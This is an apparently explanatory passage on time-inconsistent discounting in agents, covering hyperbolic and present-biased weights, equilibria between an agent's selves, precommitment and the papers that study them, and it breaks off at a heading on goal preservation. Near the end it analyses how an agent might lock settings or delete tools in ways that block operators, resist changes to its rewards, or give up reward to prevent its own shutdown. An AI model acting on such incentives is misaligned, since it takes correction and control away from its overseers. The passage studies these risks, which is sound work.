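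Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give an example of an agent that weights a payment n days away by 1/(1 + n). On Monday, the agent learns that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent wants its Tuesday self to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16. Its preference reverses because the value of the earlier payment doubles overnight, while the value of the later one rises by only half.

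The agent would not reverse if it could borrow against Wednesday's payment. At an interest rate of 10% per day, 30 on Wednesday would repay a loan of about 27 taken on Tuesday, which is better than 16. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent who can borrow and lend at a fixed rate discounts money exponentially. An artificial agent usually cannot borrow against its future rewards, so it lacks this protection.

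Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that if an advanced AI's goals emerged unpredictably from its code, those goals would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. Weights attached to fixed dates are always consistent, so the argument assumes that such an AI would measure delays from the present each time it made a decision.

Economists often replace the hyperbolic curve with a simpler rule called present-biased, quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting. An immediate reward has weight 1, and a reward n steps away has weight β × δⁿ. The δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor, and β, usually below 1, is an extra penalty on every reward that isn't immediate. (This β is unrelated to the exponent in power discounting.) With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the two payments are worth 8 and 15 on Monday, and 16 and 15 on Tuesday, so this agent also changes its mind.

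A present-biased agent compares two rewards the same way as long as both are in the future, because its penalty on future rewards applies equally to both. Its earlier and later selves disagree only when one reward becomes immediate. A hyperbolic agent's comparison, by contrast, shifts a little at every step.

### When a hyperbolic agent keeps to its plan

A hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.1 is offered the rising payment. At step 1, it values taking the payment at steps 2, 3 and 4 at 0.606, 0.625 and 0.615 respectively, so it plans to take it at step 3. At step 2, it values taking the payment immediately at 0.667 and waiting until step 3 at 0.682, so it waits. At step 3, it takes the payment of 0.750, because it values waiting until step 4 at only 0.727. The ratios between its discount weights change from step to step, but not by enough to change the best plan.

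At κ = 0.13 they change just enough to alter the agent's choice. At step 1 the agent again plans to take the payment at step 3, which it values at 0.595, against 0.590 for the payment at step 2. At step 2, however, it values the immediate payment at 0.667 and waiting at 0.664, so it stops a step early. Judged by the agent's weights at step 1, stopping early lowers the value by only about 0.005.

A short calculation shows that, in this problem, the self at step k thinks it worthwhile to wait from step t to step t + 1 only if t(t + 1) + k is less than 1/κ. This condition becomes harder to meet as k increases, so later selves are never more willing to wait than earlier ones. A hyperbolic agent may therefore take the rising payment too soon, but unlike the naive agent with a receding horizon, it never waits forever.

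An agent can endlessly postpone pursuing a larger reward when it must give up something now to get it. Lamont and colleagues observed this in a toy problem that offers a reward of 4 at any step or 1,000 at the end of a six-step path. They tried eleven values of κ, from 1.0 to 3.0. Below 1.8 the agent always took the small reward, and above 1.8 it always pursued the large one. It showed no inconsistency in either case. At κ = 1.8, it planned at every step to take one more small reward and then set off for the large one. It never set off, so all 200 of its actions departed from the plan it had made one step earlier.

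That run illustrates procrastination well, but the value of κ at which it occurred is doubtful. In Lamont and colleagues' formula, a larger κ makes an agent more impatient, but their agent became more far-sighted as κ increased. An exact planner that looked ten steps ahead, as theirs did, would have set off immediately at every value they tested. At κ = 1.8, for example, setting off at once is worth 100, while taking one small reward first is worth about 89. The threshold they found may therefore come from the program or from its approximate planning method.

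The exact planner would begin to procrastinate at a κ of about 8. At κ = 9, setting off at once is worth 21.7, while taking one small reward first is worth 4 + 18.2 = 22.2. Since the weights depend only on delay and the problem is the same after each small reward, the agent would make the same choice at every step.

### Averaging two exponential rates

An agent can also reverse its preferences when every discount rate behind its decisions is exponential. Suppose its weights are the average of those of two exponential discounters, one with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.5:

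| Steps of waiting | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | Average | Average divided by the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.757 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.806 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.898 |

The impatient half of the average shrinks so fast that after a few steps it contributes almost nothing, and the average then falls at nearly the patient rate. Its discount rate therefore declines as the wait grows, as in hyperbolic discounting.

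This agent prefers 10 now to 14 one step later, because the 14 is worth only 14 × 0.7 = 9.8 now. If both payments are one step further away, it prefers the 14, because the 14 is worth 14 × 0.53 = 7.42 and the 10 is worth 10 × 0.7 = 7. So at step 1 it plans to wait for the 14, but at step 2 it takes the 10.

Hyperbolic weights are an average of this kind. Fedus and colleagues show that averaging γⁿ equally over every γ between 0 and 1 gives 1/(1 + n), the hyperbolic weight with κ = 1. Other values of κ correspond to averages that count some values of γ more than others.

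Whether the agent should reverse at step 2 depends on what the average represents. If it expresses a belief about the world, the agent should revise it as evidence comes in. If it combines the wishes of several people, the passing of a step provides no evidence for revising it.

### Learning from survival

Suppose the agent doesn't discount at all but may not survive to collect its rewards. It knows that its chance of surviving each step is constant, and thinks this chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. At step 1, its chance of surviving one more step is 0.7 and its chance of surviving two is 0.53, which are the averaged weights from the table. In 1998, Peter Sozou published a continuous version of this argument, which Fedus and colleagues restate. If the rate of danger is constant but unknown, and the agent's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution, the agent's chance of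 surviving is a hyperbolic function of time.

Reaching step 2 is evidence that the survival rate per step is 0.9 rather than 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher rate rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.70 = 0.643. The chance of surviving the next step is then 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757. The 14 is now worth 14 × 0.757 = 10.6, which is more than 10, so the agent waits as it had planned.

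Updating removes the reversal in general. If S(t) is the agent's original chance of surviving to step t, its chance of reaching t once it has reached step k is S(t)/S(k). These weights meet the criterion for consistency because S(t) depends only on the date t, and S(k) is the same for every remaining reward. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) use weights of this form in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* to derive the best policy for an agent in continuous time.

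The agent in Miller and Yampolskiy's example would also keep to its plan if its weights were its chances of surviving to each day. On Monday, it has a 1/2 chance of reaching Tuesday and a 1/3 chance of reaching Wednesday. Once it reaches Tuesday, its chance of reaching Wednesday is 2/3, so the 30 on Wednesday is worth 20, which is more than the 16 on Tuesday.

Uncertainty about a promise has the same effect. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, a stranger offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow, and many people would take the money today because they doubt the stranger's word. Offered $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would choose the $1.1 million, since a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for another day. This pattern violates stationarity, but it gives people no reason to change their minds later, because if the offer still stands on day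 365, they have a year's evidence that the stranger is reliable.

The argument depends on the danger being the same throughout. If the chance of survival were drawn anew at each step, with 0.9 and 0.5 equally likely each time, surviving one step would give the agent no information about the next. The chance of surviving n steps would be 0.7ⁿ, which is exponential, so there would be no preference reversal to remove. Uncertainty about survival can therefore justify hyperbolic weights at the start. It can justify restarting them at every step only if each step also brings a new and unknown danger.

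### Hyperbolic agents that learn

Standard learning methods rely on exponential discounting because it lets a program calculate the value of a situation from the value of the next one using the same γ each time. Fedus and colleagues adapted these methods to hyperbolic discounting. Their agent learns the value of each action under several exponential rates at once, then takes a weighted average of these values to approximate the hyperbolic value.

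The first test was in Pathworld, where an agent makes a single choice between paths. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end. Each episode has a randomly drawn level of danger that the agent can't see. When κ fit the distribution of dangers, hyperbolic values matched the true average value of each path almost exactly, with a mean squared error of 0.002. The best single exponential rate had an error of 0.566. The hyperbolic error rose to 0.814 when κ was half the correct value and to 0.493 when it was twice the correct value.

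A reversal can't occur in Pathworld, because the agent decides only once, at the start of the episode, when the original weights are correct. In a longer task, the agent uses the same average again at every step. In the earlier example, it would take the 10 at step 2 because it again weights the two rates equally. Schultheis and colleagues criticise the method for using a stationary policy, although its weights require one that changes with time.

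Fedus and colleagues also tested the agent on 19 Atari games, and it outscored Rainbow, a strong agent that discounts exponentially, in 14 of them. They then trained an agent that learned values under several discount rates but acted on the values from only one, and it did nearly as well. They concluded that most of the improvement came from learning over several horizons rather than from acting on hyperbolic values. Learning over several horizons seems to help a neural network represent the game.

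Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, corrected the method by changing the shares over time. If rate γᵢ starts with share wᵢ, its share after t steps is wᵢγᵢᵗ divided by the sum of these terms over all the rates. For rates of 0.9 and 0.5 with equal starting shares, the shares after one step are 0.643 and 0.357, which are also the probabilities an agent would assign to the two rates after updating on its survival. A blog post about the work, with the same title, describes an agent with fixed shares as "effectively fighting its future selves". The corrected agent in effect carries out the plan that was best at the start of the episode.

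Moghimi and colleagues compared the corrected agent with three others on 50 Atari games. They trained each agent three times per game, for a fifth of the usual number of frames:

| Compared with | Games in which the corrected agent scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic agent with fixed shares | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Exponential agent, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
| Agent that learns several horizons but acts on the largest γ | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

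These results do not isolate the benefit of consistency, because the corrected agent also becomes more patient. Its discount factor rises towards the largest γ in its set as an episode goes on, whereas the agent with fixed shares stays as impatient as it was at the start. Greater patience may itself improve scores in these games. But the agent that always acts on the largest γ is both patient and consistent, and it also lost to the corrected agent in most games, so neither patience nor consistency alone explains the whole improvement. Knowing the time doesn't explain it either, because the corrected agent kept a considerable advantage over an inconsistent agent that also had a clock.

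Moghimi and colleagues use the term "preference reversal" in a way that can be confusing. In their simulated investment problem, an agent can pay for one goal halfway through or save for a more valuable one at the end. In the longer version of the problem, hyperbolic agents that ignored risk chose the early goal more often than exponential ones did. The paper calls this a preference reversal because hyperbolic weights penalise a given delay more when it comes early. But the agent follows a single plan from the start and never reverses its preference between the two goals.

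### Goals with different discount rates

The averaged weights could also belong to a household robot that serves two people. Suppose Alice discounts with γ = 0.9 and Bob with γ = 0.5, every payment benefits them equally, and the robot maximises the sum of their values. It will plan to wait for the 14 but then take the 10, even though Alice wants to wait at both steps and Bob wants the 10 at both. Reaching step 2 provides no evidence that Alice's rate is the right one, so the robot has no factual reason to change the weight it gives each of them.

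The same difficulty arises in group decisions. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that if a group's members discount at different rates, any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimous wishes either is time-inconsistent or simply follows one member.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives a version for artificial agents, starting with an agent that can work or play at each step. Playing earns 0.5, which the agent discounts with γ = 0.5. Working earns 0.3, which it discounts with γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two totals together, and at the first step its options include the following:

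| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays once and plans to work from then on. At the next step it faces the same options with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that choosing better constant weights for the two goals can't fix this problem. The theorem places three main conditions on the agent: it must maximise expected value, it must be indifferent between two prospects whenever they are equally good by every goal, and it must not change its ranking of later actions when the time for them comes. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under the first two conditions, the agent must value every prospect as a weighted sum of its values under the separate goals, with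 fixed weights.

The third demand then forces all the discount factors to be equal. If two ways of continuing from the next step are equally good by goal 1, only goal 2 affects the agent's choice, so the agent must discount the difference between them at goal 2's rate. If they are equally good by goal 2 instead, the agent must use goal 1's rate. A single agent can do both only if the rates are the same.

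This matters in practice because programs sometimes combine rewards discounted at different rates. Fedus and colleagues mention a program for difficult exploration games that used one discount factor for the game's rewards and another for rewards it generated itself. Such a program can be inconsistent even if it discounts each kind of reward exponentially.

Pitis's solution is to let the agent's combined reward depend on the past as well as the present situation, which requires one extra parameter for each goal. In the work-and-play example, the agent could multiply play's share of the combined reward by 0.5/0.9 at each step. At the second step, playing once more and then working would be worth 0.28 + 2.70 = 2.98, compared with 3.00 for working straight away, so the agent would start work as planned.

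The same method gradually takes away Bob's influence over the household robot. The robot starts by giving Alice and Bob equal weight, but after ten steps Alice has 99.7% of the total weight. At step 11, Bob cares as much about the present as he did at the start, but the robot is following a plan that gave his wishes for that step almost no weight. Keeping the weights equal would be fairer to him at step 11 but would make the robot inconsistent. Pitis discusses the same conflict for agents that serve several generations, and proposes a strategy that gives up some consistency to treat later generations more fairly.

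### Reversals caused by poor foresight

An agent may also seem to discount hyperbolically because distant rewards are hard to judge. In Gabaix and Laibson (2017), *Myopia and Discounting*, a perfectly patient agent estimates each reward by imagining it. These estimates are right on average but noisy, with variance proportional to the delay. A sensible agent therefore relies less on its estimates of distant rewards and more on its prior expectation of what rewards of that kind are worth.

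If the prior expectation is zero, the agent's average estimate of a reward n steps away is the true value multiplied by 1/(1 + αn), where α is the variance that one step of delay adds to the noise, divided by the variance of rewards in general. The agent therefore acts as if it discounted hyperbolically. With α = 1, its average estimates of Miller and Yampolskiy's payments are 8 and 10 on Monday, and 16 and 15 on Tuesday. Individual estimates vary around these averages, so the agent will often, but not always, switch from the second payment to the first.

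Gabaix and Laibson compare this to a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving early would mean a loss of 2, and hitting the pothole would mean a loss of 4. Because most potholes are small and this one is hard to see, the driver's average estimate of the loss from hitting it is only 1.3. The driver cares about the damage but underestimates it, and so stays on course and hits the pothole.

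Unlike a hyperbolic discounter, this agent has no reason to restrict its later choices. Its Monday and Tuesday selves both want the larger payment, and the Tuesday self has better information. Someone who knew the true payments could predict that the agent would often make a mistake on Tuesday, but the agent can't predict this from its own estimates.

It may not be possible to tell from choices alone which kind of agent made them. Gabaix and Laibson show that a researcher who wrongly assumed that the agent in their model was discounting would infer exactly the weights 1/(1 + αn). They suggest that the scarcity of commitment products in ordinary markets supports their account. But a naive hyperbolic discounter would not pay for such products either, because it expects to follow its plans without them.

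Giving the agent more time to think is a better test. If it averaged four independent attempts to imagine each reward, α would fall from 1 to 0.25. On Tuesday it would then value Wednesday's payment at 24 on average and would usually wait. More thought would not change the weights of a true hyperbolic discounter. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which people made more patient choices about how to spread a task over time when they had an hour to think first. In another, monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but discounted very little when the same kind of choice resembled foraging.

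## How an agent can respond to disagreement with its future selves

When an agent's present and future selves give different weights to the same rewards, thinking longer can't settle the disagreement. If the agent can't change those weights, it can ignore the disagreement, plan around it, or act now to restrict what its later selves can do.

### Three responses to one conflict

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which these responses lead to different results. The self at step 1 gives rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 weights of 2, 1 and 2. The self at step 2 gives rewards at steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1. At step 1 the agent can take a reward of 4 and get nothing more, or take a reward of 1 and continue. If it continues, it chooses at step 2 between a reward of 3 with nothing afterwards and a reward of 1 followed by a reward of 3 at step 3.

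The first self assigns a value of 8 to taking the 4. It values the sequence 1, 1, 3 at 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 and the sequence 1, 3, 0 at 2 + 3 = 5, so it would like to collect 1, 1, 3. But the second self chooses at step 2. It values the 3 at 9 and 1 followed by 3 at 6, so it takes the 3.

The naive agent goes on because it expects 9, but it gets 5. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4. The precommitting agent goes on, but first makes sure that its second self will not take the 3. A fine of slightly more than 1 for taking it is enough, because the second self then values the 3 at less than 6 instead of 9. The second self therefore leaves the 3 and never pays the fine.

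| Response | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self, from step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Sophisticated | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Precommitting | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

Both selves do better under precommitment than under the sophisticated agent's plan, which protects the first self by leaving the second with nothing. The second self would still prefer not to be bound, because it could then get 9.

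The fine is worth 1 to the first self, the difference between 9 and 8. A reward at step 1 has weight 2, so the sophisticated agent would give up to 0.5 at step 1 to set up the fine. The naive agent would give up nothing, because it expects to get 9 anyway. Lattimore and Hutter compare precommitment to a recovering alcoholic who becomes short-sighted in the evenings and so pours the alcohol away in the morning.

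An agent could also keep to its first plan without any outside device by continuing to use its first self's weights. Skalse and Abate call such a policy resolute. In their gym example, the resolute agent joins and then exercises. They prove that every episodic problem has a resolute policy, but that in some problems the policy has to depend on the time as well as the situation. Every episodic problem also has naive and sophisticated policies that depend only on the situation.

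If the weights are time-consistent, the agent's selves have no disagreement to resolve. Lattimore and Hutter prove that in that case the agent gets the same value whether it replans at every step, plans around its later selves or follows its original plan.

### A game between selves

The sophisticated agent found its plan by backward induction. It started from the last choice, predicted what the self at that step would do, then chose the best earlier action given that prediction. With more steps, it would repeat this until it reached the present.

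In Lattimore and Hutter's game between the selves, backward induction leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a policy that no self, judging by its own weights, could improve on by changing only its own action. This must hold in every situation the agent could face, including those that never arise under the policy.

Unreached situations matter because an agent can act on a false prediction about what it would do in them. Suppose the second self weighted steps 2 and 3 equally. It would then value 1 followed by 3 at 4, and the 3 alone at 3, so it would choose what the first self wants. Under the policy "take the 4 at step 1, but take the 3 if step 2 ever comes", neither self can gain by changing its action, because going on would get the first self only 5 and the second self never acts. Yet the first self stops only because it wrongly predicts that the second self would take the 3.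 Subgame perfection rules this policy out because it requires each self's choice to be best for that self even in situations that are never reached.

Backward induction needs a last step to start from, and many agents have none. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists, for any discount function, if the agent has finitely many actions and observations and the total value still to come shrinks towards zero. They set all rewards after step n to zero, solve that shorter problem by backward induction, and repeat this for ever larger n. The solutions need not converge, but there is always an infinite sequence of them that agree on more and more of the early steps. The limit of that sequence is an equilibrium of the full problem, because rewards beyond a large n make almost no difference to any given self.

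The agent with a two-step window shows how this works for the rising payment. If payments stop after step 10, the self at step 10 takes the payment. The self at step 9 waits, because 10/11 is more than 9/10. The self at step 8 knows that the next self will wait and does not count step 10, so it takes the payment. By the same reasoning, earlier selves take the payment at even steps and wait at odd steps. If payments stop after step 11 instead, the pattern reverses. As the last step n increases, the solution therefore alternates forever between two patterns, one for all even n and the other for all odd n.

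### More than one equilibrium

Both patterns are equilibria of the endless problem. Lattimore and Hutter show that there are no others, because a self takes the payment exactly when the next self would wait. The agent gets 1/2 at step 1 under one pattern and 2/3 at step 2 under the other. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self should choose the pattern that pays 2/3, since it moves first and gets more that way.

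The second self could reason the same way, however. The original pattern requires it to take 2/3, but switching to the other would let it wait for 3/4 at step 3. If every self may switch, the agent never collects anything, just like the naive agent. Foresight solves the problem only if the later selves expect each other to keep to the pattern already chosen. Lattimore and Hutter say that how the selves might choose an equilibrium is surprisingly understudied, which they see as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

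A longer window allows more disagreement. With a window of H steps there are H equilibria, and in each of them one self in every H would take the payment. If H = 100, the first self could get anything from 1/2 to 100/101, depending on the equilibrium.

The selves can't always compromise by mixing two equilibria. Skalse and Abate prove that an even mixture of two sophisticated policies may not itself be sophisticated. In the rising-payment problem, an even mixture would take the payment with probability 1/2 at each step. With a two-step window, the first self would then expect only 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 from waiting, so it would take the 1/2 immediately instead of following the mixture.

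Episodic problems have a last step, so backward induction determines what each self does unless that self is indifferent between actions. An earlier self may still prefer one of those actions. Skalse and Abate obtain a single policy by having the agent choose uniformly at random among equally good actions.

### Behavior that maximises no single sum

Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which a sophisticated agent behaves differently from every consistent agent, whatever list of weights the consistent agent uses. The agent enters one of two branches at random, each containing a copy of their earlier example that starts one step later. The left branch is unchanged, so the agent takes the 4. In the right branch, the tempting reward is 1 instead of 3. The later self then prefers 1 followed by 3 to 1 followed by nothing, so the agent can safely go on and collect 1, 1, 3.

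Both branches offer the sequences 4, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 3, but the agent takes the first in the left branch and the second in the right. Any fixed list of weights would rank the two sequences the same way in both branches. The branches differ only in a reward that the agent does not take in either. A consistent agent would ignore that reward, but it matters to a sophisticated agent because a later self might take it.

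This makes it harder to infer what an agent wants from its choices. Skalse and Abate study the related problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior when the observer already knows how it discounts. They show that for noisy versions of naive and sophisticated agents that don't discount exponentially, even unlimited observation generally leaves the rewards too uncertain to determine what an exponential discounter with the same rewards should do.

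### Computing an equilibrium

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists but do not give a practical way to find it. Gan, Hennes and colleagues provide such a method for one class of agents in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*. A Markov decision process is a problem in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. In their version, each self discounts exponentially but may use a different γ from the self before it.

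In one of their examples, the first self has γ = 0.1 and all later selves have γ = 0.8. An agent that always used 0.1 would stay in its starting state, and an agent that always used 0.8 would move to a second state. The first self predicts that if it stayed, the next self would choose an action with no immediate reward, so it moves to a third state, where it gets a reward of 4 at once and 3 at every later step. Disagreement between selves can thus lead an agent to take an action it would not take if it always used either discount factor.

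The method works if γ approaches a limit over time and no two policies tie for best at that limit. All selves from some step T onwards then prefer the same policy, so the program can work backwards from T to the present. The amount of computation grows roughly with the square of T.

Gan and colleagues also prove that the problem is EXPTIME-hard, which means that any method that always works must sometimes take time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. This holds even if γ has one value up to step T and is zero afterwards, but with a constant γ, a program can find the best policy in polynomial time. The hardness depends on writing T compactly. A T of one million takes only 20 binary digits, so a calculation that visits every step takes exponential time relative to the length of the description. If T is small, or the description has to grow in proportion to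 T, the hardness disappears.

An approximate equilibrium, in which no self could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its action, is easier to find. Ignoring distant rewards isn't enough to find one, because there would still be infinitely many selves, and what each one gets depends on what the selves after it do. Gan and colleagues instead treat γ as constant once it has almost stopped changing.

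These methods assume that the program already has a model of how the environment works. Standard methods for learning from experience assume that the rest of a best plan is always a best plan itself, which is false for inconsistent agents. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, therefore revise the policy from the last step backwards. They prove that this procedure ends in an equilibrium for problems with a fixed last step.

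### When foresight helps and when it hurts

O'Donoghue and Rabin calculated how much worse off inconsistency makes naive and sophisticated people who must do something exactly once. These people are present-biased, giving full weight to the present and half weight to every later time.

In one example, a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A consistent person writes the report on the first Saturday. The naive person puts it off, because missing the second film seems a loss of only 5/2 = 2.5, less than 3. The same thing happens on each of the next two Saturdays, so they miss the best film. The sophisticated person knows they would put off the report on the third Saturday, and so writes it on the second.

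In another example, the person has a coupon for just one of the same four films. Using it brings an immediate reward, rather than the immediate cost of the earlier example, and foresight makes the person worse off. On the third Saturday the person would see the film worth 8, because waiting for the 13 is worth only 6.5. Knowing this, the sophisticated person would take the 5 on the second Saturday, since waiting for the 8 is then worth only 4. They therefore take the 3 on the first Saturday. The naive person keeps waiting for the best film until the third Saturday, then takes the 8.

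In a third example, a person must write a paper by the end of a weekend. Writing it on Friday, Saturday or Sunday brings a later reward of 12, 18 or 18, and means missing a sports event worth 3, 8 or 13. Saturday is best, but a sophisticated person knows that when Saturday came they would put the paper off until Sunday. They therefore write it on Friday, earlier than a person with no self-control problem would.

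| Task | Consistent person | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report: value of the film missed | 3 (week 1) | 13 (week 4) | 5 (week 2) |
| Coupon: value of the film seen | 13 (week 4) | 8 (week 3) | 3 (week 1) |
| Paper: reward minus the event missed | 10 (Saturday) | 5 (Sunday) | 9 (Friday) |

These figures weight all weeks equally, which O'Donoghue and Rabin consider the natural way to judge a lapse of self-control. Using the first self's own weights can give a different answer. On the first Saturday, missing that day's film counts as 3 and missing the next one as 2.5, so the sophisticated person writes the report when the first self wants it written.

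O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same weights. When costs are immediate, the sophisticated person also does at least as well from the long-run point of view, but when rewards are immediate, either may do better. Acting early usually means settling for less, but it can save a person from a later temptation with a large reward and an even larger cost.

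Even a slight present bias can make a person give up most of a possible reward. Suppose a reward grows by 10% each week for 25 weeks, from 1 to 9.85, and the person gives every later week a weight of 0.9 relative to the current one. Next week's reward is worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of this week's. The sophisticated person works backwards from the last week and takes 1 in the first, while the naive person waits until week 24 and gets 8.95. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that if rewards and costs are bounded, a small bias can severely harm only naive people when costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

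### How large the loss can grow

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a task as a network of links from a start to a goal, where each link takes some effort. The agent counts the effort of the next link in full and multiplies the effort of all later links by a fraction β. It reconsiders its route at every junction.

In their first example, β is 1/2. The agent can take a route with costs of 16, 2 and 2, or go to a junction at a cost of 8. From the junction, one route has further costs of 8 and 8, and the other has costs of 2 and 16. At the start, the three routes seem to cost 18, 16 and 17, so the agent goes to the junction, planning to take the route with costs of 8 and 8. Once there, it sees the remaining routes as costing 12 and 10, so it takes the one with costs of 2 and 16. Its total cost is 26, although the lowest possible total was 20.

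Foresight would not have helped. A sophisticated agent would know that it would end up on the route that seems to cost 17, but it would still choose that route because 17 is less than 18. Its weights make it prefer a high-cost route that begins with a low cost, so its total cost is the same 26.

A naive agent loses the most when it can put off a task repeatedly. Kleinberg and Oren retell a story by the economist George Akerlof, who meant to post a package and put it off every day for months. Suppose the effort of posting it is a loss of 10 and each day of delay is a loss of 1. With β = 0.9, posting it today counts as a loss of 10, while posting it tomorrow counts as a loss of 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. The naive agent therefore waits, and it makes the same choice every day. After 99 days, it has lost 99 by avoiding a loss of 10.

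If the task becomes harder with delay, the loss can grow exponentially. Suppose β is 1/2 and a job that takes 1 unit of effort on the first day takes 90% more with each day's delay. Doing the job tomorrow always seems to take only 0.95 times as much effort as doing it today, so the naive agent waits until the deadline. If it has eleven days, the job ends up taking 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, units of effort. A sophisticated agent would do the job on the first day, because it would foresee that its next self would put the job off until the third day.

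Kleinberg and Oren prove that if a naive agent expends many times the minimum effort, its network must contain a large version of Akerlof's problem, possibly hidden among other links. A designer who knows the structure of a task can therefore look for long sequences of opportunities to postpone.

### Whether a naive agent stays naive

An agent that often breaks its plans could notice the pattern. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) studies a naive agent that faces the same problem repeatedly. In each new round, the agent assumes that its later selves will act as they did in the previous round, and chooses its best action given that. If the last chance to act comes T steps after the first, the agent becomes fully sophisticated within T − 1 rounds. The selves near the end are the first to predict correctly, and each round extends correct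 prediction at least one step earlier.

The method takes two rounds in the example of the report and the four films. In the first round, the agent knows that it previously waited until the fourth Saturday. Missing the last film counts as 6.5, so it writes the report on the first Saturday. It has also seen that it would act on the second Saturday if it had to, so in the second round it waits a week. The agent therefore gets the best long-run result in the first round, when it is only partly aware of its own behavior.

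Partial awareness can also be worse than none. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention people who know they will be present-biased but underestimate how much. Suppose the first self in Lattimore and Hutter's example thinks its second self will give step 2 a weight of 2, when the true weight is 3. It would expect a fine of 0.6 to be enough. But the second self takes the 3 and pays the fine, because 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 is more than 6. The first self ends up with 2 + 2.4 = 4.4, less than the 5 the naive agent gets.

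Whether an agent stays naive depends on how it plans as well as on what it knows. A program that searches for the best sequence of actions under its present weights assumes that it will control all of those actions. Even if its model of the world could predict its later choices perfectly, the search would not use the prediction. The agent studied by Hu and Zhou becomes sophisticated because its planning replaces that assumption with a record of what it actually did. A designer who wants an agent to remain naive must therefore keep such records out of its planning, not just out of its memory of one task.

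### The safety case for ignoring the conflict

A naive agent may waste most of its effort, but it has no reason to restrict its later selves. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that the chance to precommit never affects naive people in their model. A sophisticated agent does have a reason. In the film coupon example, it sees the first film, which is worth 3 to it on the first Saturday. If it could commit itself to the last film instead, which is worth 6.5 to it on that Saturday, it would do better by 3.5.

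For an artificial agent, precommitment might mean deleting a tool, locking a setting or handing a task to another program that can't be recalled. A step that stops the agent's later selves from changing course may also stop its operators from redirecting it. Even without a way to precommit, a sophisticated agent may act early to keep its later selves from choosing, as it does when it takes the 4, and this leaves operators less time to step in.

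The same difference appears when operators plan to change what the agent is rewarded for. An agent that plans as if its present rewards were permanent has no reason to prevent the change, but one that predicts its later selves will pursue something else may try to prevent the change or finish its present work first.

This protection is limited because a naive agent ignores only changes in its own preferences and can still predict what other people will do. Suppose operators intend to switch off the naive agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example after step 1. Going on would then be worth only 2, so the agent would have to settle for the reward of 4, worth 8, instead of the 9 it expected. It would give up as much as 0.5 of reward at step 1 to prevent the shutdown, the same amount the sophisticated agent would give up to bind its second self.

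A naive agent also has no reason to avoid restricting its later selves. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that a person who is indifferent about a commitment does not make it, but a naive agent would accept any commitment that left its present plan intact and came with a reward of as little as 0.01.

Lesmana and Pun favor sophisticated planning over precommitment for a learning agent that acts on a person's behalf, because such an agent should be able to revise its plan as circumstances change. A complete policy already specifies what to do in every situation the agent can foresee, so their argument applies mainly to situations that its model leaves out. An agent in such a situation can often recover if it has only planned around its later selves, but not if it has precommitted by destroying its other options.

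Operators can themselves restrict a naive agent's choices to reduce its losses. Kleinberg and Oren show that removing options can help an inconsistent agent, although it never helps a consistent one. In their first example, closing the junction would make the agent take the route that costs 20. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, removing the reward of 3 at step 2 would let the naive agent collect the full 9. The first self would not object, because it does not plan to take the 3. The second self would give up as much as 1 at step 2 to get the option back, so the operators have to remove it before then and make sure the agent can't restore it.

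## What each kind of agent would change about itself

An agent that can rewrite its own program doesn't have to penalize its later selves or plan around them, because it can change how much weight they give to different times. Some agents would gain nothing from this. Others would gain from one change, which can make them care about a much longer or much shorter stretch of the future than their designer chose.

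### The goal-preservation argument

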